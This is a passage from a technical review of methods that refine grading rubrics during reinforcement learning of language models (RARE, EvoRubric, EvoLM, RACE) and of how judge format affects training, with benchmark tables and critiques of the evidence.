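To isolate the effect of a single revision, the researchers split the run in two at the first rewrite of each shared rubric, about a sixth of the way through training. Both branches had the same checkpoint, optimiser state, random state and order of prompts. One kept the old rubric and the other used the revised one, with no further changes for 20 steps. Averaged over the three video types, the branch with the revised rubric led by 0.12 points after five steps and 0.79 after 20.

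This tests cause and effect better than comparing separate training runs, but chance still affects which branch learns more, because the branches generate different scripts once they diverge. The revised rubric finished ahead for all three video types, which would happen one time in eight if it made no difference. The experiment also tests only an early rewrite of a shared rubric, not the per-request replacements that produced the largest gain, or revisions late in training, when the model should have the least left to learn from a fixed rubric.

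RARE's own data suggest that it discards some criteria too soon. The researchers sampled eight new scripts for each of 940 requests whose criteria it had replaced. At the end of the first pass through the data, at least one script fell short of the new criteria for 53.4% of the requests, and at least one fell short of the discarded criteria for 44.0%. By the end of training, these figures were 43.4% and 33.7%. Eight full marks in one group are therefore weak evidence that the generator has mastered a requirement.

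Because GPT-5.4 both wrote the new criteria and scored the final scripts, it may have favoured scripts that met its own standards. A blind human comparison partly addresses this concern. Five computer science doctoral students judged 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which method had produced each script, with three students rating each pair. Most raters preferred the flaw-based version in 38 pairs and the fixed-rubric version in 13. The other nine pairs were ties or had no majority. Counting each of these as half a win gives refinement a preference score of 70.8% (95% confidence interval 60.0% to 80.8%).

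That is good evidence that readers can notice the improvement, but the scripts came from one training run per method for each video type, so the interval leaves out variation between runs. The students also compared RARE with the weaker of the two fixed baselines.

The gains were smaller on other kinds of writing, scored by evaluators that had no role in training. On WritingBench, the generator scored 8.22 out of 10 before training, 8.26 after training with the fixed rubric and 8.34 after training with RARE. On BiGGen Bench, a test of general abilities marked out of 5, the scores were 4.035, 4.152 and 4.259, in the same order. Each result comes from one training run.

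### Can refinement replace experts?

*EvoRubric* tests refinement in medicine, writing and science. The generator compares its own answers and proposes new criteria, while the original rubric remains in use. The table gives the average over five benchmarks.

| Training reward | 8 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 48.30 | 54.53 |
| Fixed rubric | 52.90 | 59.05 |
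| Rubric refined by an untrained model | 53.19 | 59.07 |
| Rubric refined by the generator as it trained | 56.28 | 61.13 |

In the third row, an untrained rubric writer the same size as the generator added only 0.29 and 0.02 points, less than the usual variation between runs. Using GPT-4.1 as the writer helped more on HealthBench, where the smaller generator scored 42.25, compared with 38.89 for the fixed rubric. But on LLMEval-Med, a Chinese medical benchmark, the scores were 52.92 and 52.95. Adding criteria during training was therefore not enough, and the benefit depended on which model wrote them. This fits Ong and colleagues' finding that DR Tulu's method barely improved on fixed rubrics.

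*EvoRubric* also compares rubrics from experts with rubrics from a model, using the 8-billion-parameter generator on HealthBench.

| Author of the original rubric | Fixed | Refined during training |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 38.89 | 45.13 |
| Experts | 41.83 | 44.64 |

With fixed rubrics, expert-written ones scored 2.94 points higher than model-written ones. With refinement, the model-written rubrics scored 0.49 points higher, which is within the variation between runs. Refined model-written rubrics also beat fixed expert rubrics by 3.30 points. On this benchmark, refinement made up for the lack of expert rubrics in training, though the test still used criteria written by physicians.

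The result may not extend far beyond HealthBench, which supplied the medical training prompts. On LLMEval-Med, refining the model-written rubrics added only 0.80 points over leaving them fixed. The HealthBench gain was also smaller with the 14-billion-parameter generator, at 2.56 points instead of 6.24.

A generator's HealthBench score can also rise when many of the added criteria are unsound. In one ablation, the researchers removed the frozen model that screens new criteria. Annotators experienced with medical rubrics judged 39.1% of the criteria for 20 prompts invalid, compared with 5.1% in the full method. The generator trained without screening still scored 43.13 on HealthBench, well above the one trained with the fixed model-written rubric. But its LLMEval-Med score fell from 49.25 before training to 47.81, a decline that would not have been visible from HealthBench alone.

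The method also depended on components other than the screening step. When the researchers removed five components one at a time, including the reward for writing good criteria, every resulting version scored below the fixed rubric on LLMEval-Med.

People also compared responses to 50 medical prompts. They preferred the full method in 42% of cases and refinement by an untrained model in 28%. Against refinement by GPT-4.1, the full method led 48% to 38%. With so few prompts, chance could easily explain either lead. The full method did best on conciseness and relevance, while the alternatives more often won on completeness. Neither comparison included a generator trained on a fixed rubric, so the results don't show whether refinement itself led to responses people preferred.

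### Refining only when scores stop separating

Chen and colleagues argue that earlier methods refine rubrics on a schedule, whether or not the rubrics need it. To check, they re-ran EvoLM with its usual 50-step phases and tracked the rubrics and scores for 100 fixed prompts.

| Training step | 200 | 400 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubrics in a valid format | 70% | 87% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
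| Groups with advantage collapse | 32% | 27% | 27% | 29% | 44% |

By step 1,000, 44% of the groups had tied scores, which gave the generator no training signal. Its average score on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 to 61.0 between steps 500 and 1,000. Regular refinement evidently didn't keep the rubrics informative, but the refinement schedule may not be the cause. The share of rubrics in a valid format fell as ties became more common, so broken rubrics may explain some of the ties. Some benchmarks also left little room for improvement, as the generator already scored 95.8 on GSM8K at step 500.

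RACE sorts the prompts before each generator update. It counts a group of eight responses as uninformative if the standard deviation of their scores is at most 0.03, or if at least 70% of the pairs are tied. RACE adjusts these limits during training, aiming to set aside about a fifth of the groups. For an uninformative group, it measures how much the responses differ in wording and meaning. If both differences are small, it skips the group. Otherwise it attributes the similar scores to the rubric, skips the group for now, and stores the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses for training the rubric writer. Informative groups train the generator as usual.

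Blaming the rubric for a tie is sometimes a mistake, because two different responses can be equally good. The rule on ties can also discard useful information. If seven responses score 1.0 and one scores 0.2, 21 of the 28 pairs (75%) are tied. Under the initial limits, the generator learns nothing from that group, even if the low-scoring response made a dangerous error. But the same rule protects the generator when the judge has wrongly marked down a single response.

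RACE uses a second rule to switch between training the generator and training the rubric writer. It tracks the share of groups with high, nearly equal scores, smoothed over recent steps. When this share reaches 40%, RACE switches from the generator to the writer. It switches back when the writer's average reward over five steps is no more than 0.005 above its average over the previous five. RACE also adjusts these thresholds during training, aiming for phases of about 25 steps for the generator and 12 for the writer.

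The rubric writer's reward for each stored pair is

reward = m_new / max(|m_old|, 0.05), limited to the range −1 to 1

where m_old is the gap between the two scores under the old rubric and m_new is the gap under the new one. If the old gap was 0.2, a new gap of 0.1 earns 0.5 and a new gap of 0.2 earns the maximum of 1. The writer therefore gets full reward for separating the pair only as widely as the old rubric did. The formula demands a wider gap only when the old one was below 0.05. When the old scores are exactly equal, a fixed tie-breaking rule chooses the supposedly better response, so the order the writer has to reproduce is arbitrary.

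The full results cover eight benchmarks, with Qwen3-8B as the generator and a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter judge for all the rubric methods.

| Benchmark | Skywork reward model | Untrained Qwen3-8B rubrics | GPT-4.1 rubrics | Rubrics as Rewards | RRD | RLCER | Rubric-ARM | EvoLM | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 95.3 | 94.0 | 95.6 | 95.8 | 95.9 |
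| MBPP+ | 66.2 | 58.4 | 65.1 | 68.6 | 59.2 | 67.9 | 62.3 | 68.5 | 68.7 |
| BBH | 54.9 | 66.8 | 71.7 | 62.5 | 69.4 | 68.6 | 64.4 | 67.6 | 72.3 |
| MMLU | 82.0 | 83.4 | 84.8 | 84.8 | 84.8 | 84.8 | 83.8 | 85.3 | 86.1 |
| PopQA | 25.2 | 31.7 | 30.7 | 32.2 | 32.6 | 30.4 | 32.8 | 30.5 | 33.8 |
| GPQA | 46.2 | 56.9 | 54.9 | 52.5 | 56.0 | 49.6 | 56.9 | 54.2 | 56.1 |
| ZebraLogic | 56.4 | 84.3 | 81.9 | 84.1 | 82.6 | 69.1 | 83.1 | 82.3 | 83.9 |
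| AGI-Eval | 81.6 | 83.9 | 82.9 | 87.3 | 88.9 | 84.3 | 87.2 | 86.4 | 87.5 |
| Average | 63.5 | 70.1 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 71.1 | 68.6 | 70.8 | 71.3 | 73.0 |

RACE beat EvoLM on every benchmark. But the other three methods that train a rubric writer scored between 68.6 and 71.3, so they didn't clearly beat the three kinds of fixed rubric involving GPT-4.1, which averaged 71.0 or 71.1. RLCER and Rubric-ARM had the same disadvantages here as in the EvoLM study.

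Chen and colleagues took the scores for these rival methods from earlier work instead of running the methods for the table. The eight columns before RACE match the scores in Li and colleagues' paper on EvoLM, so the developers of one competitor produced the scores for all the others. Copied scores can hide differences in set-up, but it is somewhat reassuring that when Chen and colleagues re-ran EvoLM on five benchmarks, its results were within 1.1 points of the published scores. They did not re-run it on BBH, where RACE has its largest lead over EvoLM.

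The table also leaves out a strong baseline from Li and colleagues' study, in which the rubric writer finished training before the generator started. The better of its two versions averages 71.8 on these eight benchmarks, above EvoLM and 1.2 points below RACE. So on these tests, a frozen rubric writer did slightly better than one that kept adapting.

RACE's lead also depends on its settings. The average fell to 71.4 when the researchers aimed to set aside a tenth of the groups instead of a fifth, and also when they shortened the phases. Most of the variation came from BBH, where RACE's three configurations scored 72.3, 66.4 and 63.8. Chen and colleagues ran RACE three times but don't report the spread, so it is hard to tell how much of the lead comes from the method rather than tuning or luck.

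The refinement schedule may matter less than has been suggested. If rubrics had to follow the generator closely, frequent switching should have helped EvoLM, but the shortest phases did worst. Li and colleagues tried phases of 2, 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps, and the generator averaged 67.9, 68.5, 68.6, 69.3 and 68.7 respectively over twelve benchmarks.

All eight benchmarks in the RACE comparison have known answers or tests that a program can run, so the results don't depend on a judge's taste. But they provide little evidence about advice or creative writing, where developers most need rubrics. AlpacaEval, the open-ended benchmark on which EvoLM had trailed rubrics from GPT-4.1, is missing from the table.

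The small judge also complicates the comparison. EvoLM and RACE train their rubric writers on this judge's scores, so the writers learn to produce rubrics it can apply. GPT-4.1 had no such training. Part of the advantage of co-evolution could therefore come from adapting to a weak judge, and that advantage might shrink with a stronger one.

Li and colleagues also froze EvoLM's finished rubric writer and used it to train two other generators, which separates the quality of the learned rubrics from their ability to adapt. Qwen3-4B averaged 65.2, compared with 64.4 with rubrics from GPT-4.1, and Llama-3.1-8B averaged 46.9, compared with 45.7. The learned rubrics were therefore still somewhat useful for generators they had never adapted to. But Llama's AlpacaEval score fell from 22.6 to 18.4, so the benefit again did not extend to open-ended requests.

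### Is a more accurate judge a better teacher?

A more accurate judge does not always train a better generator. The Skywork reward model averaged 86.4% on RewardBench 2, compared with 49.2% for RACE's rubrics and small judge, yet it trained the weakest generator in the table. This is evidence against the idea that refining rubrics helps by making scores more accurate.

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the rubrics fixed to study the judge's role. They trained generators with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters on medical and science prompts, varying the judge's size (3 billion or 20 billion parameters) and how it gave its verdicts. A 120-billion-parameter model that took no part in training graded the final responses. The table shows the published scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over both generators and four test sets.

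| How the judge responds | 3-billion judge | 20-billion judge |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons, then yes or no | 34.1 | 35.2 |
| Yes or no only | 34.9 | 35.0 |
| Yes or no, then reasons | 35.9 | 35.3 |
| Reasons, then a score from 0 to 10 | 34.4 | 36.3 |
| Reasons and yes or no, all criteria at once | 32.9 | 34.8 |

In the usual format (first row), using the larger judge added 1.1 points. Asking the smaller judge for its verdict before its reasons added 1.8, which put it slightly ahead of the larger judge in every yes-or-no format. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's mistaken reasoning can lead it to the wrong verdict. Wahi found that giving reasons first worked better when a judge rated code repositories, so neither order is a safe default.

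Scoring responses from 0 to 10 produced the clearest conflict between a judge's accuracy and its usefulness for training. With the larger judge, these scores led to better generators than yes-or-no verdicts did in seven of eight comparisons. Yet on fixed responses, the judge's accuracy, measured against the majority view of three stronger models, fell in all four settings tested. The finer scores broke ties that yes-or-no verdicts left. If one response meets a criterion partly and another barely, a yes-or-no judge may fail both, while scores of 6 and 2 give GRPO a difference to learn from. Razin and colleagues had predicted this trade-off between a judge's accuracy and its ability to separate responses.

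Accuracy still mattered in other tests. Judging all the criteria in one request saved money but lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings, and the resulting generators scored lower in 10 of 16 comparisons. The smaller judge became more lenient, especially towards criteria in the first half of the rubric. Judging the criteria together also produced more ties, so the generators' lower scores can't be attributed to reduced accuracy alone.

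The differences in the table are small, and the results come from generators much smaller than those developers deploy. The 20-billion-parameter judge also belongs to the same model family as the final grader, which may give it a slight advantage. If finer scores also help larger generators, however, changing the judge's scale could be an easier way to resolve some of the ties that prompt researchers to rewrite a rubric. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the two methods.
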